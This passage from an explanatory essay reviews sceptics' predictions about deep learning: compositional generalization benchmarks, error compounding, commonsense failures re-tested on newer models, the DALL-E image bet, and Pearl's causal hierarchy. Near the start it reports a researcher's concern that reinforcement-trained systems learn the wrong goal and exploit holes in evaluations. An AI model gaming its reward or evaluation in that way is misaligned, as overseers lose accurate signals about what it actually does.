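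### What became of the complaints

Research on reinforcement learning solved the Atari complaint and much of the sensitivity to settings. Pretraining avoided the problem of starting from nothing, and so most of the difficulty of finding any reward at all. Irpan said in January 2024 that deep reinforcement learning from scratch had always been "insane" except as a way to compare methods, and that he had got his wish to see reinforcement learning applied to models already trained by other means. He wasn't happy about it, because people who worked on human feedback told him that almost any algorithm would do if the preference data were good, so the technique had become useful without many of the improvements he had hoped to make.

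The complaint about rewards is still valid, and it matters more now that the systems are more capable. In December 2024, a few months after he moved to AI safety research at Google DeepMind, Irpan wrote that reinforcement learning and search are "uniquely awful" at learning the wrong goal or finding holes in an evaluation. He thought a system that had learned mostly from human examples would be 5 to 50 times more likely to do what people intended than an equally capable one that had learned mostly from rewards. Developers have been moving towards systems that learn mostly from rewards.

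## Whether networks could combine familiar parts in new ways

In 2018, Marcus took the Breakout agent's trouble with an extra wall as indirect evidence for a much older objection to neural networks. The objection is that networks learn patterns in their examples but not the rules for combining familiar parts into new cases. A person who learns the made-up verb "to dax" immediately understands "dax twice" and "sing and dax". Researchers call this ability compositional generalization.

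In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the classic argument that neural networks were not plausible models of the mind, because nothing in their design guarantees what the two called systematicity. As *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) summarises the argument, anybody who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", because both sentences combine the same parts by the same rules. A program that applies grammar rules has systematicity automatically, since a rule for "X loves Y" works for any X and Y.

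But a network might learn to be systematic even if its design doesn't guarantee it. Other researchers replied that human thinking is less rule-like than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. Settling either point required experiments.

### Copying binary numbers

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) recounts an experiment he ran in the late 1990s. He trained a small network to copy four-digit binary numbers, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit. The training used only even numbers, which end in 0. The network then copied new even numbers such as 1110 correctly, but when given the odd number 1111, it typically answered 1110.

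The cause is how gradient descent changes the weights. The change to a weight leaving an input unit is proportional to that unit's activity. The last input unit is always 0 during training, so its weights keep their random starting values. The correct value for the last output unit is also always 0, so training pushes its output toward 0 whatever the other digits are. Each output unit has its own incoming weights, so learning to copy the first three digits does not make the fourth unit copy as well. Marcus found that adding more layers, or more units in each layer, made no difference.

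He describes this as a failure to extrapolate beyond the range of the training examples, as opposed to interpolating between them. But whether a case is inside that range depends on how the data are written. The number 9 lies between 8 and 10, which were both training examples, so it is an easy interpolation if numbers are treated as quantities. Written as the binary string 1001, it is outside the range because no training example ended in 1, and the network turns it into 1000. A network that received each number as a single quantity could learn to multiply it by 1, and would then copy 9 correctly. Marcus acknowledges that such results depend heavily on the encoding.

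The result also doesn't carry over directly to networks that reuse the same weights in many places. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, apply what they learn about a circle in one corner of a picture to the other corners. Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3 and its successors, reuse their weights at every position in a text. Reusing weights removes the problem with the last digit, but not the general difficulty of handling things that training barely covered or left out. Marcus mentions a later system that could correctly add as many as six ones but failed with seven or more.

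### Jumping twice

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), Lake and Baroni tested the objection on modern networks. Their test, SCAN, has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, which a network must translate into sequences built from six actions. "Jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. They tried 180 configurations of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and then write out the actions one at a time. The table gives the best result for each division of the commands into training and test sets.

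| Training commands | Test commands | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" alone, plus all commands without it | Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" alone, plus all commands without it | Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

One network scored about 93% on random commands after training on only 4% of the commands, so it wasn't just memorising them.

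"Turn left" was much easier than "jump" because the left-turn action also appears in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the network saw it in many contexts. It saw the jump action only as the answer to the bare command. Lake and Baroni compared the network's internal representations of commands on a scale where 1 means pointing the same way and 0 means unrelated. "Run" scored 0.73 with "look", but no command scored above 0.15 with "jump", so the network had not learned to represent jumping as similar to running.

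Training examples that combined "jump" with other words raised accuracy only gradually, to 38.3% with eight different combinations, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A system that had learned what "twice" means would have needed no such examples. The errors were also strange. For example, one network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

Lake and Baroni concluded that recurrent networks "fail spectacularly" when they have to extract systematic rules. A small English-to-French translator had the same problem. After training on 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy" with its translation, the translator got only one of eight new sentences containing "daxy" right, such as "you are not daxy". It got all eight right with "tired", which appeared in 80 different constructions in its training data.

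Learning a verb from a single bare command may be an unfair test, so a 2018 follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar*, tested new combinations of words that the network already knew in other combinations. It reported results that strengthened the original conclusion. But Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, found that SCAN did not always test the kind of generalization it was meant to. Models that did well on it did not necessarily do well when they had to translate the actions back into commands.

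### Special designs and harder tests

Researchers soon built networks to pass SCAN. One design treats interchangeable words alike, so that whatever it learns about "run" also applies to "jump". *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization* (2022) reports that this design scored between 92% and 100% on three divisions of SCAN but only 15.9% on the one with longer sequences. Systems with symbolic parts did better. The program in *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) used a network to write a grammar from 100 examples, and scored 100% on all four divisions on which it was tested. *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines* (2020) also describes a system that reached 100%, but in the 2022 comparison that system scored about zero on a different artificial test, so a perfect score on SCAN could reflect how well a design suited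 SCAN.

Two harder tests used more realistic English. The first, CFQ, asks a network to translate questions about films and companies into database queries. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, built it to measure how new the combinations in a test are. A network might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then face "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" The parts, which they call atoms, are equally common in training and testing, while the combinations, or compounds, differ as much as possible:

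compound divergence = 1 − Σ p^0.1 × q^0.9

Here p is a compound's share of the training set, q is its share of the test set, and the sum runs over all compounds. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no compounds in common. Because p is raised to a small power, whether a compound appears in training at all matters much more than how often it appears. A 10% share of the training set gives a factor of 0.79, and a 1% share still gives 0.63.

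On a random split of CFQ, three kinds of network scored 97% to 99%. At a divergence of about 0.7, they scored 15% to 19%, even with about 96,000 training questions. Divergence predicted accuracy much better than the difference in length between training and test examples did. *-CFQ* (2020) notes that accuracy also fell as divergence rose for designs that targeted compositional generalization.

In Kim and Linzen's test, COGS, networks must translate a sentence into a logical formula that represents its meaning. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training but as an object in the test. Their networks scored 96% to 99% on ordinary test sentences and 16% to 35% on new combinations like this one.

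The average combines very different results for new words in old structures and for new structures. Networks could sometimes handle "hedgehog" in a new position, which *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out amounts to filling a fixed template. They scored at or near zero on new structures. After training on sentences with up to two levels of nesting, they could not handle "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced". In 90.3% of errors on deeper nesting, the network stopped writing too early. Making one of the networks five times larger did not help.

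COGS probably exaggerated the problem. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of how the formulas were written had a large effect on scores, so a network could score poorly because of notation even when it might have understood the sentence. All these networks were also tiny by later standards, with around ten million weights, and they learned English only from the test's training sentences.

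### Asking a language model to take it step by step

Large pretrained models did not solve SCAN straight away. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou, Schärli and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 a few worked examples and tested it on the longer sequences. It scored 16.7%, less than the best recurrent network of 2017. When the examples included written-out reasoning, a method known as chain-of-thought prompting, it scored 16.2%.

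Their own method first showed the model how to break a long command into shorter ones. "Look around right thrice" became "look right", then "look around right", then the whole command. The model then translated each in turn, with its earlier answers included in the prompt. Accuracy rose to 99.7%, with 13 errors in the whole test. The method used eight examples of splitting commands and 14 of translating them, whereas earlier specialised systems had trained on more than 15,000. The model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, since it did so badly with an ordinary prompt.

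However, the researchers had supplied much of the method. They chose the 14 examples to cover the meaning of every SCAN command and used the splitting examples to show the model how the grammar worked. The model itself applied that method to commands much longer than the examples.

Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues extended the approach to the harder tests in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022). They reached 95% on CFQ, where the best specialised system had scored under 91%, and 99.2% on COGS. For CFQ they drew their examples from a pool of 1,000, about 1% of the training data. But they needed separate prompts to find clauses, noun phrases and verb phrases, and a hand-written procedure to choose examples that matched the sentence's structure. Their results show that a language model could follow a compositional procedure, but not that it would find one without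 help.

### Practising on new languages

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), using a different kind of training. They trained a standard transformer, with 1.4 million weights and no symbolic parts, on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In one task "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "repeat three times", while another would have different words and rules. Each task came with a few examples and some new phrases to interpret. Word meanings changed from task to task, so memorising them was useless and the network had to learn how to work out meanings from the examples and combine them. This approach is called meta-learning, or learning to learn.

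Lake and Baroni then gave 25 people and the network the same 14 examples of an unfamiliar language. People followed the language's rules in 80.7% of their answers, and the network did so in 82.4%. On answers longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%.

These figures are close partly because the training deliberately included typical human mistakes at about the rate people made them. The network's best run is better evidence of its ability, since it got every item right when it chose the most probable answers instead of sampling. The test's grammar was new to the network, so it could not have memorised the answers.

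A variant of this training also nearly eliminated errors on the parts of SCAN and COGS that test new words and word combinations.

| Test | Error with ordinary training | Error with meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, combinations with "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, familiar structures | 6.08% | 0.87% |

This result contradicts Fodor and Pylyshyn's strongest conclusion, since an ordinary network behaved systematically after suitable training. But the network still got every item wrong on SCAN's longer sequences and on the new sentence structures in COGS. Lake and Baroni argue that meta-learning can handle new items when the task as a whole resembles the training tasks, and that these tests differed too much from those tasks.

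In an announcement for New York University, Devitt reported that both people and the small network did better than GPT-4 on this kind of task. Baroni thought large language models had improved at compositional generalization but still struggled with it, and that the new training could help them too.

### Multiplication and long chains of steps

Longer calculations were a separate difficulty, because a model has to combine many steps correctly to get one answer. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on three tasks: multiplication, logic puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without using any two that are next to each other. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew.

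More training on the tasks did not fix this. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out every intermediate step had the same result. They also kept training well past the point where scores levelled off, in case the model needed longer to learn the rule. This extra training cost $90,000 across the two formats and did not improve results on larger problems.

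The training set had no multiplications of a four-digit number by a two-digit one. When the models got these right, their written working still contained at least one mistake 82.3% of the time. A model can also get part of an answer right without doing the whole calculation, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. Dziri and colleagues found that the partial calculations behind correct answers were more common in the training data than those behind wrong ones. They concluded that the models were matching pieces of familiar calculations instead of applying a general method.

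They also gave a mathematical argument that long calculations must fail. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and one error spoils the answer, the chance of getting n steps right is:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, a model completes 10 steps correctly 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps almost never. Results from Zhou's team fit this pattern well. The team asked GPT-3 to join the last letters of a list of words, one word at a time. Accuracy fell from 94% for four words to 74% for twelve. An error rate of 2.7% for each added word reproduces all five of their results to within two percentage points.

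But this is an argument about error rates, not a fixed limit on the length of a calculation. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, a model can do ten times as many steps with about the same chance of success. Errors also need not be permanent. Dziri and colleagues' second formula allows for a probability c that a step puts an earlier mistake right. In a very long calculation, the chance of being correct then settles at:

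c / (c + ε)

They assumed that a model would recover from a mistake only by luck, so its chance of recovering at each step would be far smaller than its chance of making an error. If a model checks its work and corrects half its mistakes at the next step, then with an error rate of 1% it would be right 98% of the time, however long the calculation was.

The experiments covered GPT-3, ChatGPT and the 2023 version of GPT-4, so they are poor evidence about later models trained to reason at length. The very large programming projects that Redwood Research describes need many more steps than a multiplication. But a model working on one can run its code and fix what fails, so these projects show that models can complete long chains of steps with correction, not how many steps they can get right without it.

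### Wider training or a general rule

A sceptic can reply that these successes came from training on a wider range of cases, and that no network learned a general rule. The gradual improvement with more "jump" commands supports this, as does GPT-3's failure on multiplications larger than those it had practised. In Kim and Linzen's experiments, training on 100 examples of each new word instead of one raised accuracy on new words in familiar structures, but not on new structures.

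The reply is weaker against the 2023 meta-learning result, because that network could handle new words from a few examples once it had practised learning words, whereas the 2017 network had to be trained on many combinations containing "jump". *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a similar result, in which a network that had practised on many related tasks could handle combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples. This practice is still wider training, but it produced a skill that applied to words whose meanings the network had not been trained on, which is most of what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by systematicity.

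Perfect accuracy is also too strict a test of whether a network has learned a general rule, because people would fail it. People tested on Lake and Baroni's invented language broke its rules about one time in five, often by translating each word as a single symbol or keeping the symbols in the order of the words. These errors don't show that they couldn't understand "dax twice". Complete failure just beyond the training range, as on SCAN's longer sequences, is better evidence that a network lacks the rule.

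Ordinary text may give models some practice at learning new words, because writers often introduce a term and then use it in several ways. The review *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) concludes that, at least in some cases, a large model trained to predict the next word learns to combine parts given in its prompt. If so, developers could keep improving this ability with broader data, even without a network that extends every rule without limit. The sceptics' reply would still be a reason to expect failures on structures that are rare in the data, but not an early end to progress.

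## Everyday understanding: published failures tried on later models

Sceptics often published the exact questions that a model had got wrong, so anyone can try them on later models. Each question can serve as a small prediction made on a known date, because a critic who thinks a wrong answer shows that the method can't produce understanding should expect later models of the same kind to keep failing on similar questions.

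Some of the earliest examples come from a 2015 review of common-sense reasoning by Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. They asked whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Marcus repeated the questions in 2018 and took them as a sign that such problems were beyond deep learning without very different tools alongside it. He had not tried them on a model, and as far as he knew, nobody had attempted anything like them with deep learning, so they don't record a failure.

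### The Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque had already proposed a more careful test for machines, based on pairs of sentences that differ by only a word or two. In one pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, or because "it" is too small. People see at once that "it" means the trophy in the first case and the suitcase in the second. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A crude rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gives the same answer for both sentences, so it has exactly a 50% chance of being right.

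No program did much better than chance in a 2016 competition based on the Winograd Schema Challenge. Three years later, programs built on pretrained language models scored 72.5% in May and 90.1% in November on the standard set of 273 sentences. Davis, one of the test's designers, had written most of the sentences. He, Marcus and others concluded in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) that the test was easy for people and easy to mark, but did not adequately measure common sense. The designers had wrongly assumed that a machine would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, as people do.

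The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that he expected engineers to find clever tricks for the schemas, a single narrow problem, without making progress on understanding. By the summer of 2022 Davis was confident that GPT-3 would do well on the schemas, as he mentions in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*.

The designers are right that a high score on one kind of question can't establish broad common sense. But if a machine can pass without common sense, the failures of 2016 didn't show that a machine would need it to pass.

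### Tests of GPT-2 and GPT-3

In January 2020 Marcus published a set of prompts that GPT-2 had completed badly. It added one trophy to two others and got five, and it wrote that someone who grew up in Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. Marcus thought it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

That August he and Davis turned to GPT-3. According to their article *GPT-3, Bloviator*, OpenAI kept putting off their requests for access, so a colleague ran the prompts for them. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists 157 tests of about 80 distinct prompts, most of them run at two settings. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They had written the prompts to be difficult and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. If the game gave a reasonable answer, they dropped the prompt and kept no record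 of it. The 45% failure rate is therefore a poor measure of how often GPT-3 failed in general, and Marcus and Davis themselves called the totals "essentially meaningless".

In Marcus and Davis's best-known prompt, a thirsty person with a bad cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice. GPT-3 had the person drink it and added "You are now dead." At the same setting, it put the person in hospital after a teaspoon of bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and Marcus and Davis counted those three answers as successes. The similar endings suggest that GPT-3 was continuing a typical poisoning story regardless of what the person drank. If so, some of the successes were no better evidence of understanding than the failure.

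Marcus used the grape juice example again in Nautilus in March 2022, but OpenAI had updated GPT-3 by then. That June, the blogger Scott Alexander tried 15 of the published prompts on the newer version. In *My Bet* (2022), he judged that it got between five and seven of nine GPT-2 prompts right, and scored it 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. In its answer to the grape juice prompt, the person with the cold took a sip to find out whether grape juice spoiled the taste. An earlier post, *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, had reported better results on Marcus's GPT-2 questions, but its prompt instructed the model to answer as the physicist Stephen Hawking, which made it clear that the answers should be correct, not just plausible continuations.

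Davis and Marcus responded by rerunning their whole list, and in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) they reported 40 successes on 80 prompts, or 50%, compared with 45% in 2020. The new version gave fewer bizarre answers, but some answers were worse than before. When asked how many frogs were on a log after two of six left and three more arrived, the original had correctly answered seven, but the new version answered five. It also answered that suntan lotion had no effect on the drink.

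They rightly pointed out that Alexander had tested only prompts that the old version got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not decline. GPT-3's answers also varied from run to run, so it would have got some of these prompts right on a second try even without an update.

*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reports that GPT-4 answered all 15 of Alexander's prompts correctly. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since a model with a 50% chance on each prompt would get all 15 right about once in 33,000 attempts (2¹⁵). But only six of the 15 came from the list on which GPT-3 had barely improved.

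### What Marcus and Alexander disagreed about

Marcus accepted that the models were getting better at particular examples. His reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), argued for judging them by whether the same kinds of failure kept appearing, not by whether a particular prompt still caused one. He thought models still lacked any real understanding of the physical and social world. He offered to bet that he and Davis, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day.

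Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), he argued that such failures don't show that a model lacks an essential component. He had put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73%, against 63% for GPT-3. Young children reason worse than adults, but nobody concludes that they are missing a part of the brain. One child is a tiny sample, but the example shows why you can't tell from mistakes alone whether an ability is weak or missing. Alexander gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical questions, perhaps doing better than a ten-year-old.

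### The octopus and the Andromeda galaxy

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had made a more theoretical argument in 2020, in *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts replying in place of one of the people. It can manage small talk. Then a bear attacks the other person, who has only sticks and asks for help. The octopus can't give any, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything in the world. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They also tried a similar plea on GPT-2, which gave useless replies.

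The octopus argument is about a limit on what can be learned from text alone. Good advice about bears from a later model would not refute it, because the web is full of such advice, while the octopus had read only two people's messages. For the same reason, the argument doesn't predict which questions a model trained on most of the web will get wrong.

Hofstadter tried GPT-3 on questions that nobody would have answered in writing. In 2022 he reported in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* that GPT-3's answer to one was that the Andromeda galaxy would break into infinitely many parts if a grain of salt fell on it. He called the model "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea.

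*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* replied that GPT-3 could often recognise nonsense if the prompt told it to answer nonsensical questions with "yo be real". Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, in which case it would also reject sensible questions that were odd enough. A later comment on the reply reports that ChatGPT got Hofstadter's examples right, although chatbots of that generation still often made things up.

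In a 2023 interview, Hofstadter said the speed of progress had caught him off guard. *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk* quotes him comparing the feeling to the terror of "an oncoming tsunami". The change was perhaps less sudden than it looked, because *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI* notes that he had said similar things in private since at least 2014. Although he had changed his mind about how powerful the systems would become, he still did not trust what they wrote. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes his later warning against treating systems with no experience outside text as reliable authorities on the world.

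### The bet on images

The exchange between Marcus and Alexander had started with DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022. It often muddled descriptions of several objects. Given a prompt for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a slightly better model to fix most such problems within months. A reader called Vitor thought DALL-E 2 made these mistakes because it lacked a model of the world, and that truly solving the problem might require human-level AI.

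In June 2022 they bet $100 on five prompts. Besides the astronaut, these included a llama with a bell on its tail and a stained-glass picture of a woman with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. On 1 June 2025, they would give the best available model ten tries at each prompt. Alexander would win if it got at least three of the five right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

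Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022) that Google's Imagen had succeeded on three prompts. His readers disagreed, so professional raters at the data-labelling company Surge AI judged the pictures. They accepted only one, of a man looking at a cat wearing a top hat. In the other two, a llama's bell wasn't clear enough, and a farmer's basketball that should have been red was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew his claim.

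The raters tried again in January 2024. Surge AI's *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* gave DALL-E 3 two out of five and Midjourney none. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows that forecasters had put the chance of success in 2023 at 90%. In late 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Google's newer model four, though Alexander counted three.

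GPT-4o drew all five prompts correctly on the first try in June 2025, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Alexander had been right that the problem would soon be solved, but it took three years instead of a few months. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), he admitted that GPT-4o still failed on a longer prompt about a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result but thought the bet had been stupid, because developers can prepare training data for any known problem. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. The model failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

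The table brings together the main re-runs.

| Test | Published | Model that failed | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 2010–2011 | All entrants to the 2016 competition | 90.1% for a fine-tuned language model, November 2019 |
| Nine of Marcus's GPT-2 prompts | January 2020 | GPT-2 | 5 to 7 for updated GPT-3, June 2022; all 9 for GPT-4, 2023 |
| Six of Davis and Marcus's GPT-3 prompts | August 2020 | GPT-3 | 4.5 for updated GPT-3, June 2022; all 6 for GPT-4, 2023 |
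| Davis and Marcus's whole list | August 2020 | GPT-3 (45% right) | 50% for updated GPT-3, June 2022 |
| Hofstadter's nonsense questions | 2022 | GPT-3 | ChatGPT reportedly gets them right |
| Five image prompts | June 2022 | DALL-E 2 (none right) | 2 for DALL-E 3, January 2024; all 5 for GPT-4o, June 2025 |

### Whether developers had patched the failures

Marcus had suggested in 2022 that OpenAI might be adding critics' examples to its secret training data. Developers could write training examples to correct a well-known failure, or they could collect the question by accident along with the rest of the web. A commenter on the GPT-4 results doubted that accidental collection would help much, because the posts that made these questions famous mostly repeat the model's wrong answer without giving a better one.

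Researchers can test for patching by comparing models' scores on published questions with their scores on new ones of the same kind and difficulty. If developers have only patched the answers to published questions, only those scores will rise, whereas general improvement will raise scores on both sets. Patching and general improvement can happen together, so lower scores on the new questions don't rule out real progress.

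*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on MMLU, a 57-subject exam. Most lost accuracy as the wording of the questions moved further from the original. The researchers also hid parts of the questions or answer options and asked the models to fill them in. By this measure, they judged that the models had memorised 72.5% of the sampled questions on average. That figure is probably too high, because it counts partial matches, and a model that knows a subject can roughly guess a missing answer option. DeepSeek-R1 had the most partial matches on hidden options, but it never reproduced a hidden word exactly and lost little accuracy when the questions were reworded.

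In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) studied common sense more directly. They reworded sentences from WinoGrande, a much larger successor to the Winograd schemas, and tested several families of open models. Random guessing would get about 50% of the answers right.

| Model | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 72% | 62% |
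| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 78% | 70% |
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 54% | 53% |
| Pythia, 12 billion weights | 63% | 52% |

The larger Pythia model did better only on the original wording, which looks like patching. But Gevers and colleagues searched Pythia's training data and found none of the sentences, so memorisation can't be the cause. They had also changed how they scored the answers, which may explain part of the drop. In the Llama 2 family, the largest model beat the smallest by 9 points on the original wording and by 12 on the reworded sentences, so the improvement was not limited to the published versions.

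They did find signs of memorisation on the older Winograd schemas, many of which appear in web text. In samples of 100 sentences, rewording lowered the largest Llama 1 model's score by 23 points on these schemas but by only 10 on WinoGrande test sentences whose answers had never been public. All these models are old by the standards of 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the latest ones.

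Unpublished questions give a cleaner test because a system cannot have memorised the answers from the web. One version of the Winograd challenge used test sentences from an unreleased collection. Kocijan and colleagues report that systems in 2018 did no better on it than always giving the most common answer, while a system in June 2019 scored 89.0%. The designers' objection still applies, because training on similar sentences can teach a system this one task without giving it broader common sense.

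There is less evidence from everyday prompts, but it supports the same conclusion. Alexander tried a similar new example alongside each of Marcus's prompts and found no sign that OpenAI had added the originals by hand. Marcus's 2025 test of GPT-4o was a less fair comparison because it asked for five characters with strange bodies, which are harder to draw than anything in the bet. When he tried a prompt closer to those in the bet, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, GPT-4o got it right.

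One of Marcus's own examples also counts against the idea that developers quickly patch published failures. In 2022, he made a horse riding an astronaut famous as a test of image generators. When he tried it on Google's Imagen 4 in June 2025, the model failed all four times, as he reported in *Image generation*. In April 2026, Willison shared a picture from OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. Training on the original prompt alone would probably not have been enough to produce that picture.

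## Whether text prediction could yield a model of the world

In the image bet, Vitor blamed DALL-E 2's mistakes on its lack of a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change, which a system can use to predict and plan. Two Turing Award winners had already given reasons to expect this problem to persist. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that data alone cannot teach a network about causes. LeCun argued that text contains too little about the physical world, and that errors accumulate as a language model writes.

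### Pearl's three levels

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, divided questions into three levels. A person with a headache can ask one about aspirin at each level:

- Association: do people who take aspirin tend to recover? This is P(Y | X), the probability of recovery, Y, among people who took aspirin, X.
- Intervention: will my headache go away if I take aspirin? Pearl writes this as P(Y | do(X)), where "do" means that somebody sets X deliberately instead of just observing it.
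- Counterfactual: I took aspirin and my headache went away, but would it have gone anyway?

His first premise is that nobody can answer a question at one level using only information from a lower level. To see why, suppose that half of all headaches are severe, and that people take aspirin for 80% of severe headaches but only 20% of mild ones.

| Headache | Recovery with aspirin | Recovery without aspirin |
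|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 80% |
| Severe | 50% | 40% |

Aspirin helps in both rows. But most people who take it have severe headaches, so only 58% of them recover, against 72% of those who don't. A network that learned to predict recovery from aspirin use alone would make accurate predictions and give bad advice. The remedy is to average over all headaches, Z, in their natural proportions:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) × P(Z)

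This gives 70% with aspirin and 60% without. But the formula assumes that severity affects who takes aspirin. If aspirin made headaches severe, the correct figures would be the original 58% and 72%. Both explanations fit the data equally well, so somebody has to supply the causal assumption or run an experiment.

Pearl's second premise is that deep learning works only at the level of association, because it optimises some property of observed data. He concluded that it could not reason about actions or explanations. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he called deep learning's achievements "just curve fitting", though he was impressed by how many problems curve fitting had solved. He expected that people would first have to program models of reality into machines, perhaps within ten years, and that machines would later propose and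 test their own models.

### What a network can learn about causes from text

The first premise is a mathematical result, and no later system has refuted it. The second fits language models badly, because text records interventions as well as passive observations, in reports of clinical trials and in people's accounts of what they did and what happened next. A model trained on the statement that aspirin relieves headaches gets information about an intervention from people who carried it out. Pearl also accepted that children learn the effects of interventions through play, and that AI planners learn them by acting. By the same reasoning, a system trained by reinforcement learning can learn more than associations too.

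LeCun agreed that machines needed causal models but disagreed that people had to write them. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, recorded around the end of 2021, he said that a system could learn causes by including its own actions among the inputs to its model, or perhaps by watching others act. He pointed out that humans had learned their causal models somehow, whether as individuals or through evolution.

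Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) wrote that machine-learning programs couldn't tell whether a crowing rooster makes the sun rise or the other way round. Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues tested language models on similar questions in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023). They gave the models pairs of quantities, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one affects the other. Their best method, which used GPT-4, was right 97% of the time.

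The models did much worse when they couldn't rely on familiar facts. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave 17 models descriptions of correlations between variables with names like A and B, and asked whether a causal conclusion followed. The models did little better than chance. Together, these results suggest that the models of 2023 had learned many causal facts from text but were poor at working out new ones from statistics.

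*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates Pearl's argument for today's models and concludes that their apparent causal reasoning must come from regularities in training data and not from genuine understanding. Most of what a model learns in pretraining probably does come from such regularities. But it doesn't follow that the models lack understanding, since most people also learned from others that aspirin works. Pearl's result does mean that a system looking for new causes needs experiments or sound causal assumptions, as human scientists do.

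### How much of the physical world is in text

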